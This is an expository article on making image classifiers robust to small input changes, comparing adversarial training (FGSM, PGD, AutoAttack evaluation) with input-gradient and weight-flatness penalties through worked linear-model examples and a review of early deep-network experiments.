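# Adversarial training and flatness regularisation compared as ways to make a model robust to input changes

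## The two training objectives and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training and flatness regularisation are two ways to train a machine-learning model so that small changes to its input do not change its prediction. Most of the research on them concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In adversarial training, the network learns from pictures that a search algorithm has altered, within a set limit, to increase the network's error as much as possible. Flatness regularisation uses the original pictures and adds a term to the training objective that grows when small changes to the inputs, or to the network's weights, change the error sharply. Flatness with respect to inputs is a different property from flatness with respect to weights.

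### A classifier and an adversarial example

A neural network classifier computes a score for each possible label from an input x and predicts the label with the highest score. The network's weights, written θ, determine how it computes the scores. When the input is a picture, x is a list of numbers. A photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, has 150,528 numbers at the usual size (224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel).

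The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with θ held fixed. It has one entry for each colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

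Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the input gradient to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They moved every entry of a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, following the sign of the gradient at that entry. On GoogLeNet's scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look identical. GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy a gibbon, according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the pictures. The altered copy is an adversarial example, an input very close to an ordinary one but built so that the classifier gets it wrong.

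### Training on the worst change within a budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, with one entry per colour value, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. E is the average over pairs of an input and its label, in practice those in the training set. The inner maximisation holds the current weights fixed and finds the change that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered inputs. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, hardly any input would have a change within the budget that fools the network.

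Random noise is easier to produce than the worst change of the same size, but it is a weaker test. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so in many cases it barely changes the loss. Random trials are also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

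The meaning of the budget depends on the norm used to measure δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so under a budget of 4/255 every colour value can change by up to four of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On an ImageNet photograph with values between 0 and 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can change nine values from 0 to 1, which an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 rules out. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 is within that ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 6, twice the ℓ2 budget.

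No one can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training relies on approximate attacks. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that should raise the loss. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant for an ℓ2 budget that divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length instead of taking signs.

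Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, each of size α, and computes a new gradient at every point it reaches:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

If a step leaves the budget, the projection Π moves the result back inside it. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original value. PGD-3 takes three such steps.

A made-up image with only two values, (0.50, 0.20), and a budget of 0.02 shows how FGSM and PGD differ. Suppose the gradient at that image is (3, −0.1). FGSM takes a single step to (0.52, 0.18). Both values change by the same amount, although the second gradient entry is much smaller, because both methods use only the gradient's signs. PGD with steps of 0.01 moves first to (0.51, 0.19) and recomputes the gradient there. If the gradient is now (2, 0.4), the second value should increase instead of decrease, and the next step leads to (0.52,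 0.20). If the signs stay the same, the third step reaches (0.53, 0.21), and the projection brings the first value back to 0.52. PGD ends at (0.52, 0.21), which FGSM could not find because it computes the gradient only at the original image.

How close PGD comes to the true maximum has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-following attacks tend to do about equally well, though the experiment could not rule out isolated higher peaks that such attacks miss.

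### Penalising sensitivity instead

Flatness regularisation drops the search over altered inputs and adds a second term to ordinary training:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · S(θ, x, y) ]

S is a measure of how sensitive the loss is near the current point, and λ sets how much S counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. When λ is very large, the penalty outweighs the loss, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is for the network to give the same answer to every picture, which makes it completely insensitive but useless.

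The simplest S is the size of the input gradient. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses its squared ℓ2 length, and traces the idea to "double backpropagation", a 1992 method of Drucker and Le Cun. The method is called "double" because training uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, once to get the input gradient and then again, through that gradient, to find how the weights should change to make it smaller.

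Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, instead penalise the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They multiply this sum by ε, so ε sets the strength of the penalty rather than the limit of a search. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as linear around x, justifies replacing the search with this penalty when ε is small.

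However, the slope at x may not describe the loss a distance ε away, so the two objectives can differ. Adversarial training evaluates the loss at an altered input, but only the one its search found. A gradient penalty evaluates the slope at the unaltered input and relies on it staying about the same out to distance ε.

Some penalties measure the gradient beyond the original input. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) defines flatness by the largest ℓ1 gradient norm anywhere within the ℓ∞ budget. If this maximum is G, no change within the budget can raise the loss by more than ε times G. This is a stronger guarantee, but finding G again requires a search over altered inputs.

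### Flat in the input or flat in the weights

All the penalties so far concern input-space flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the input changes slightly. "Flatness" is also used in an older sense, weight-space flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights change slightly and the input is fixed. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) distinguishes the "input loss landscape" from the "weight loss landscape", and places both adversarial training and gradient penalties among the methods that flatten the input loss landscape.

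The two training objectives can differ even for a model with one weight w and one input x. The model predicts wx, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is the squared error, (wx − 1)².

- With w = 10 and x = 0.1 the prediction is exactly right. Raise the input by 0.01 and the prediction becomes 1.1, a loss of 0.01. Raise the weight by 0.01 instead and the loss is 0.000001. This model is flat in its weight and steep in its input.
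- With w = 0.1 and x = 10 the prediction is right again, but the figures change places. A step of 0.01 in the input now costs 0.000001 and the same step in the weight costs 0.01, so the model is flat in its input and steep in its weight.

A flatness method may try to make the loss flat with respect to either the weights or the inputs. For the weights, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define sharpness as the largest rise in the training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Their method, SAM, minimises the loss at that worst nearby point, and they designed it to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports average-case as well as worst-case flatness, and measures each on both the ordinary loss and the loss under attack.

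Flat weights might also help against altered inputs. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that a change to either x or W disturbs the product Wx that the next layer receives. A network that tolerates disturbances from one source may therefore tolerate them from the other. This makes the connection plausible, but the one-weight model shows how the argument can fail when the weights are large and the inputs small. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) describes the connection as a longstanding hypothesis that had stayed largely informal.

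Another problem with weight-space flatness is that its measured value can change even when the classifier does not. In a network built with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction the same. But the loss now responds differently to a step of fixed size in either layer, so a flatness measure can change. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) starts from this problem. The rescaling does not affect the input gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes.

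### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An attack may miss some failures, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

The choice of attack therefore matters a great deal, and FGSM is a poor test. The 2018 survey cites ImageNet error rates of about 63 to 69% under FGSM for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, so a sixteenfold larger budget raised the error rate by only about six points. Carlini and colleagues add that FGSM's inventors never meant it as a strong attack, and that no evaluation should rely on it alone. PGD is stronger but can also fail, for instance through gradient masking, where a model looks robust only because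 its gradients no longer guide the attack.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed two features of standard PGD for many bad measurements. One is the fixed step size. The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to nothing when the network is extremely confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

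- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same procedure on a different loss, one that does not change when all the network's scores grow by a common factor;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treat AutoAttack as the community's usual test, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 as the standard setting on ImageNet.

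A robustness figure can't be interpreted without the attack, norm and budget used to measure it. In Croce and Hein's tables, one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack listed but 0.00% against the second, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Another model scored 42.55% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) offers a template for a complete claim, which states the model's accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 against an attacker with full access to the model.

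Even a complete robustness claim applies only to the input changes it specifies. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not stay within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, but they defend tests that use these limits, arguing that a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A fair comparison of the two objectives has to match training compute and clean accuracy as well as the attack. Training compute differs because each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass to every training step, whereas a gradient penalty needs a second differentiation but no search. Clean accuracy can also differ, since a larger ε or λ may increase robustness but cause more errors on ordinary images. The remaining question is which objective leaves the model more accurate under attack when the attack budget, training compute and clean accuracy are all equal.

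## A linear classifier, where the two objectives can be compared exactly

Adversarial training has to search for the worst input change, which takes a lot of computation and may not find it. For a linear classifier, a line of algebra replaces the search. One can then calculate the adversarial loss and the gradient-penalised loss for the same weights and see where they differ. Flatness here refers to the loss as a function of the input, with the weights held fixed.

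### From a budget to a penalty

Gradient penalties rely on the first-order, or straight-line, approximation of the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ

The attacker cannot affect L(x), so the worst change δ has the largest dot product with the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker moves every entry by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, as FGSM does, and gains ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best δ points along the gradient and the gain is ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. An ℓ1 limit applies to the total of all changes, so the attacker changes only the entry where the gradient is largest in absolute value. For a gradient of (3, −4), the three gains are 7ε, 5ε and 4ε.

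The norm on the gradient is the dual of the norm on δ. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest dot product of g with any vector of length at most one in the original norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to first order, an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the input gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu and Huang, 2015) had earlier derived a family of gradient penalties from a single framework for adversarial examples.

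For the usual ℓ∞ budget, the rule gives:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

The left side is the adversarial training objective for one input, and the right side is the penalised one.

### The exact adversarial loss of logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts whether an input x has label y = +1 or y = −1. It computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value and b is a constant offset, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)).

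A change δ shifts the margin by y(w·δ), so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₁. The loss always rises as the margin falls, so the change that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. The worst loss within the budget is therefore exactly

log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM reaches this maximum in its single step.

The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is p‖w‖₁, where p = 1/(1 + exp(m)) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Adding ε times this norm as a penalty gives the loss log(1 + exp(−m)) + εp‖w‖₁.

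The table uses one point with m = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10, so p is 0.119. It gives the point's losses at two budgets, before and after tripling w and b. The second-order estimate adds the next Taylor term, which uses the curvature of the loss.

| Weights | ε | Clean loss | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.246 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
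| Original | 0.3 | 0.127 | 0.485 | 0.957 | 1.313 |
| Tripled | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 3.05 |

At ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the margin from 2 to 1. The predicted label stays the same, and the first-order estimate of the loss under attack is about a fifth too low. At ε = 0.3, the margin falls to −1 and the label flips. The first-order estimate is 0.485, below the loss of 0.693 for a point exactly on the decision boundary, so it wrongly implies that the point is still classified correctly.

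The gradient penalty never overestimates the increase in loss here, because the logistic loss is convex and its tangents never lie above it. The second-order estimate is closer, which motivates curvature penalties, but at ε = 0.3 it is still more than a quarter below the true loss.

### Larger weights with the same decision boundary

Tripling w and b multiplies every score by three. No score changes sign, so every input, attacked or not, keeps its label. The smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the decision boundary, m/‖w‖₁, stays at 0.2 (2/10 before, 6/30 after), so the model is exactly as robust as before. Yet at ε = 0.3, the penalised loss falls from 0.485 to 0.025, while the adversarial loss rises from 1.313 to 3.05.

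The penalty falls because it is the product of ‖w‖₁, which grows in proportion to the weights, and the wrong-label probability p, which shrinks almost exponentially as they grow. If the direction of w stays fixed, the penalty on a correctly classified point peaks at a margin of about 1.28, where the model gives the right label a probability of 78%. Past that peak, larger weights reduce the penalty, so training can lower its objective by making the model more confident without moving the boundary. With tripled weights, the loss is flat at the original input, where the penalty measures it (the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 0.07), but very steep at the attacked input a short distance away (28.6).

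*Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) derives a lower bound on the size of the change an attacker needs. Under this bound, a small gradient is enough to guarantee robustness only if the loss is also well below the level at which the label can change, and the straight-line approximation stays accurate out to distance ε. The paper's example is temperature, a number that divides the final layer's scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients, but it also pushes all the probabilities towards equality, which closes the gap between the loss and the level at which the label can change. Lowering it widens the gap but makes the steepest slope grow without limit. In both cases the guaranteed distance goes to zero.

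A different loss can avoid the problem. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that where cross-entropy is low, it reveals little about the shape of the surrounding loss, because predictions with different confidence can have similar losses there. They therefore measure slope and curvature on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong score. In logistic regression the corresponding quantity is the margin, whose gradient has ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ at every input, however confident the model is.

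### What misclassified training points change

Enlarging the weights can reduce the clean loss or the penalty only for points on the correct side of the boundary. When m is negative, larger weights push p towards one, so both terms grow. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin (2018) treat the length of the weight vector as a scaling factor on the loss function. They show that when this length is large, the logistic loss is almost zero for correctly classified points and proportional to the distance from the boundary for misclassified ones.

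Suppose the training set also contains a point with a margin of −0.5. At ε = 0.3, tripling the weights raises its penalised loss from 2.84 to 9.06. The same change lowers the loss on each point like the one in the table by 0.46, so it takes fourteen of them to outweigh one misclassified point. Even with that many, increasing the weights further soon stops reducing the total loss, because the loss on each correctly classified point can fall by only another 0.025, while the loss on the misclassified point keeps rising.

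This limit applies only while the model still makes training errors. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, on pairs of MNIST digits with 3,000 images per class. As they weakened the regularisation, the boundary tilted to fit a few difficult training images and ended up very close to the rest of the data. Once a model fits every training point this way, the limit no longer applies and the model is easier to attack. Deep networks often fit their whole training set, so confidence can make their loss look flat too.

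Larger weights also reduce the adversarial loss, but only on points that the model already classifies correctly under attack. The example point is still classified correctly at ε = 0.1, and tripling the weights cuts its adversarial loss from 0.313 to 0.049. At ε = 0.3 the attack causes the point to be misclassified, and tripling the weights more than doubles the loss.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) assumes that some linear classifier gets every training point right even after the worst change within the budget. Gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss, at any constant step size, then makes the weights grow without bound. The direction of the weights converges to the one that maximises the distance between the decision boundary and the attacked data.

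That direction can differ from the one ordinary training finds. One of Feng and Paudice's examples has two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, with a budget of 0.25 and no offset. Ordinary training turns the weights towards (2, 1), using both input values. Adversarial training turns them towards (1, 0), because an attacker can reduce the first point's second value to zero. Convergence is slow, with the remaining gap in direction shrinking like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps. This expression is still about 0.19 at a million steps. Feng and Paudice also prove a limit that ordinary logistic regression does not have: for any budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss remains above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the budget.

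### Weight decay as the alternative penalty

ℓ1 weight decay, an old technique, penalises ‖w‖₁ directly by minimising log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues call the adversarial loss "somewhat similar" to this, but stress that adversarial training subtracts the ℓ1 term from the margin instead of adding it to the loss. If the model becomes confident enough, the adversarial loss levels off and the term's effect can disappear. The weight decay penalty still applies however confident the model is, so they describe weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training.

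The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds one, so the weight-decay loss with λ = ε is never lower than the adversarial loss. At ε = 0.3, the example point has a gradient-penalised loss of 0.485, an adversarial loss of 1.313 and a weight-decay loss of 3.127. With tripled weights, the three values are 0.025, 3.05 and 9.00. The gradient penalty underestimates the adversarial loss and weight decay overestimates it. However, tripling the weights raises the weight-decay loss along with the adversarial loss, while the gradient-penalised loss falls.

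Overstating the damage can hinder training. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues obtained good results by adversarially training maxout networks, a type of deep network, with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025, one hundredth of that ε, left the network stuck with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

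Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, dispute part of this account. They first correct the formula printed by Goodfellow and colleagues, which omitted the label from the attack direction, so that the ℓ1 term raised the loss for one class and lowered it for the other. They then argue that the term fades only when predictions are confident and correct, which a linear model can achieve only when ε is small. With a larger ε, many attacked points stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where the loss is nearly linear and the term acts just like weight decay.

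Their experiments allow a direct comparison at similar clean accuracy. The task is to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 with logistic regression at ε = 0.25, where Goodfellow and colleagues had found that FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Galloway and colleagues report these results:

| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |
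| ℓ1 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| ℓ2 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |

FGSM is the strongest ℓ∞ attack on a linear model, so no other attack within the same budget would raise these error rates. Adversarial training gives an error about 14 points lower than the better form of weight decay. A much stronger ℓ1 penalty, with λ = 32, reduced the FGSM error to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues give no clean error for that model, so this result does not settle the comparison.

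Galloway and colleagues still prefer weight decay because of attacks outside the ℓ∞ budget. An attacker who turns a few well-chosen pixels fully on can reduce the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, while a model with ℓ2 weight decay loses accuracy slowly under both this attack and ℓ∞ attacks. This is a good reason not to rely on one budget, but a weaker argument against adversarial training itself, since they say the few-pixel attack also works on a model trained with strong ℓ1 weight decay. Adversarial training and ℓ1 weight decay both keep ‖w‖₁ small, and a model can do that by relying on a few pixels.

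Adversarial training also failed completely in their experiment at ε = 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

### Exact equivalence for support vector machines

For some losses, a robust objective and a penalised one are equal with no approximation. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), which is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the following two expressions are equal for every choice of w and b:

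- the largest total hinge loss that an attacker can cause by moving the training points, when the sizes of all the moves add up to at most c;
- the total hinge loss on the unmoved points plus c‖w‖, where the norm on w is the dual of the norm that measures the moves.

The proof requires that no linear classifier gets every training point right. At least one point is then always on the wrong side of the boundary, where its hinge loss increases linearly. The attacker can use all of c on that point and raise the total loss by exactly c‖w‖. Dividing c among several points cannot raise it more, because the hinge loss is no steeper anywhere else.

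The equality can fail if the data are separable. Suppose every training point has a margin of at least 2, with ‖w‖ = 10 and c = 0.1. The attacker can lower one margin by at most 1, which leaves every hinge loss at zero, but the penalty still adds 1. Xu and colleagues note that the penalised loss is then only an upper bound. This matters in practice because some widely used versions of the support vector machine first map the data into a space where they are always separable.

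The theorem also depends on the training points sharing one budget. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues use it gives each input its own budget of c, so n training points can move by a total of nc. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative because they allow the worst change to every point at once. With separate budgets, the full penalty applies to a point only if its margin is already below 1, and no penalty applies if its margin is large enough. The theorem therefore explains why ordinary regularised support vector machines tolerate some disturbance, but it does not show that adversarial training is equivalent to a fixed penalty.

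Squared error allows an exact formula even with separate budgets. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) writes the adversarial least-squares problem with the weight norm inside the square. If r is the prediction error on the unaltered input, the worst loss under an ℓ2 budget is

½(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)² = ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖₂ + ½ε²‖w‖₂²

The first term on the right is the clean loss, the second is exactly the gradient-norm penalty, and the third is ℓ2 weight decay, which a first-order penalty leaves out. When the model fits a point perfectly, r is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero whatever the weights are. This is why the two one-weight models in the previous section both have an input gradient of zero at their training point, although one is steep in its input and the other is flat.

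### The dual-norm argument for networks

A deep network has no closed form like these, but it has an input gradient at almost every point, so the first-order rule still applies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the rule to reinterpret the version of adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues first tried, which averages the losses on the original and attacked inputs. For small ε, the loss on the attacked input is about L + ε‖∇ₓL‖, so the average is about L + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖, which is the original loss plus a gradient-norm penalty with weight ε/2.

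Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also use the dual norm to estimate how vulnerability depends on image size. Goodfellow and colleagues had reasoned that if the weights have a fixed average size, an ℓ∞ attack can change the output of a linear unit with d inputs by an amount proportional to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that standard initialisation shrinks each weight in proportion to 1/√d, so the sum of the weights' absolute values grows like √d. They prove that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient also grows like √d in most common network designs before training. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so by this estimate the same ℓ∞ budget does about seven times as much first-order damage.

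Training might not preserve this pattern, but in tests on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to up to 256 pixels per side, the gradient norm still grew with √d after ordinary training and mild adversarial training. Stronger adversarial training weakened the growth and eventually removed it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

The weight-scaling problem also applies here. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant changes its cross-entropy, and therefore the measured damage, without changing its decisions. They checked the first-order rule using attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, only about a third of the standard ImageNet budget.

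## The first direct comparisons of gradient penalties with adversarial training

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups trained deep networks with gradient penalties and with adversarial training, then attacked both. Gradient penalties aim for flatness in input space. In the earliest results, the two methods performed about equally well. Adversarial training did better once researchers used stronger attacks and larger perturbations.

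### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun designed double backpropagation to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Each training step runs as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its input gradient.
2. The squared ℓ2 length of the input gradient, multiplied by λ, is added to the loss.
3. Another backward pass computes the derivative of this total with respect to every weight.

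The last step takes more work than usual because the weights affect the penalty through both earlier passes. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) joins the forward and backward passes end to end and treats them as a single network of twice the depth. Differentiation then runs back through the backward pass and then the forward pass.

For example, in a one-weight model with loss (wx − 1)², w = 2 and x = 1 give a loss of 1 and an input gradient, 2w(wx − 1), of 4. The penalty is the square of that gradient, 16. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2, and the derivative of the penalty is 8w(wx − 1)(2wx − 1), or 48. With λ = 0.1, the penalty contributes 4.8 of the total derivative of 6.8. Both contributions are positive, so both reduce the weight under gradient descent.

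The penalty's derivative with respect to the network's weights combines the input gradient with mixed second derivatives, taken once in the inputs and once in the weights. Software can compute this combination without building the full matrix of second derivatives. Yu and colleagues contrast this with penalising the curvature of the loss in the input, which they knew no efficient way to do in 2018.

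### One-step attacks on small networks

Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They used three sets of small greyscale pictures: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). On each set they trained the same small network four ways: with an ordinary loss, a squared ℓ2 gradient penalty, adversarial training, or an older defence called defensive distillation.

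Their adversarial training was weaker than Mądry and colleagues' version. It averaged the loss on ordinary images with the loss on FGSM images at ε = 0.3, and never used a multi-step attack.

They then attacked every model with FGSM images computed from its own gradients (a direct attack) and with FGSM images computed on each of the other models (a transferred attack). Against transferred images, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the budget used in its training, and the gradient penalty was generally better beyond that. The 2017 paper concluded that the penalty increased robustness "as much or more than adversarial training".

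Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), covers the same experiments but draws more cautious conclusions. It reports that the penalty did slightly better than adversarial training on FGSM images transferred from undefended models, but worse on direct attacks, where the accuracy of the penalised models fell faster as ε grew. Direct attacks matter more here because robust accuracy is supposed to reflect the worst change within the budget, and an image computed for another model is unlikely to contain that change.

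Even the gradient penalty's lead on transferred images is partly due to the set-up. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried a range of values for λ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM images from a validation set, provided that clean accuracy stayed at 97% or more of its usual level. This tuned the penalty for the kind of attack on which it did better, while adversarial training had one fixed budget.

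Combining gradient penalties with adversarial training on SVHN gave the best robustness to direct FGSM attacks and to images transferred from undefended or adversarially trained models. This is likely because the two defences fail on different images. Among FGSM images made for the adversarially trained model on MNIST at ε = 0.4, those that fooled that model were largely different from those that fooled the penalised model. But images made for a penalised model fooled every other model, including the one trained with both methods.

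By later standards these attacks were too weak to settle the comparison:

- FGSM takes one step, and so did the targeted variant for which they reported accuracy, which moves the image towards a chosen wrong label.
- Transferred images do not use the gradients of the model under attack.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack changes a few pixels at a time, so it does not measure accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget.

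They ran the targeted attack for 10 to 15 steps but reported no accuracy for it, because the altered digits often looked more like the attacker's target than the original. In a pilot study, 11 people judged pictures that had fooled a model. On MNIST, they chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the pictures that had fooled the penalised model, against 2.0% for the undefended one. When a picture looks more like the target, a model that gives the target label is arguably right. However, these MNIST pictures came from the saliency attack, and the study did not include an adversarially trained model, so it cannot be used to compare the two methods.

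The choice of norm may also have made the penalty less effective. By the dual-norm rule, the matching penalty for an ℓ∞ attack is ℓ1, but Ross and Doshi-Velez used ℓ2. In a thesis, Ross compares the two penalties on CIFAR-10 under FGSM changes of two pixel steps and finds that models trained with the ℓ1 penalty tend to be more robust.

In *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) penalised the ℓ1 norm of each output's gradient, instead of the loss gradient, on MNIST. They tested three networks with direct FGSM attacks at ε = 0.3. The table gives accuracy under attack for the penalty alone at its strongest setting, for FGSM adversarial training, and for the two together.

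| Network | Penalty alone | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 45.1% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| B (convolutional) | 6.4% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| C (fully connected) | 29.9% | 95.5% | 96.6% |

Clean accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.4% in all nine cases, so it does not explain the gaps. The test attack was the same one used in adversarial training, which favours the two right-hand columns. Even so, the penalty alone kept only 6% to 45% accuracy against a single-step attack, which is weak by any comparison, and Seck and colleagues concluded that it "does not suffice" by itself. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by one or two points on networks A and C and lowered it by about one point on network B. On network C, the gain peaked at λ = 50, and at λ = 1000 the combination did worse than adversarial training alone.

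### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation, the fourth method in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiment, showed that a small gradient does not guarantee robustness. The method trains a network with its scores divided by a large number, here 50, and removes the division afterwards. The scores are then so far apart that the network becomes extremely confident and the gradient of its cross-entropy loss almost disappears. On MNIST and notMNIST, the gradient was often too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. FGSM relies on the gradient's sign, so in those cases it returned the picture unchanged, which made the model look robust. However, adversarial images generated using another model fooled it easily.

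This is gradient masking, caused by the same growth in confidence that shrank the logistic penalty when the weights tripled. A gradient penalty trains the model directly to have small gradients, so it may also cause masking.

Ross's thesis argues that the penalised models did not mask their gradients. Adversarial images built from those gradients fooled all the other models. The penalised models were also more vulnerable to direct attacks than to attacks transferred from other models, the reverse of what masking usually produces. Both results are good evidence that the gradients were useful for constructing attacks, but they leave open whether a multi-step attack would have found much worse changes than FGSM did.

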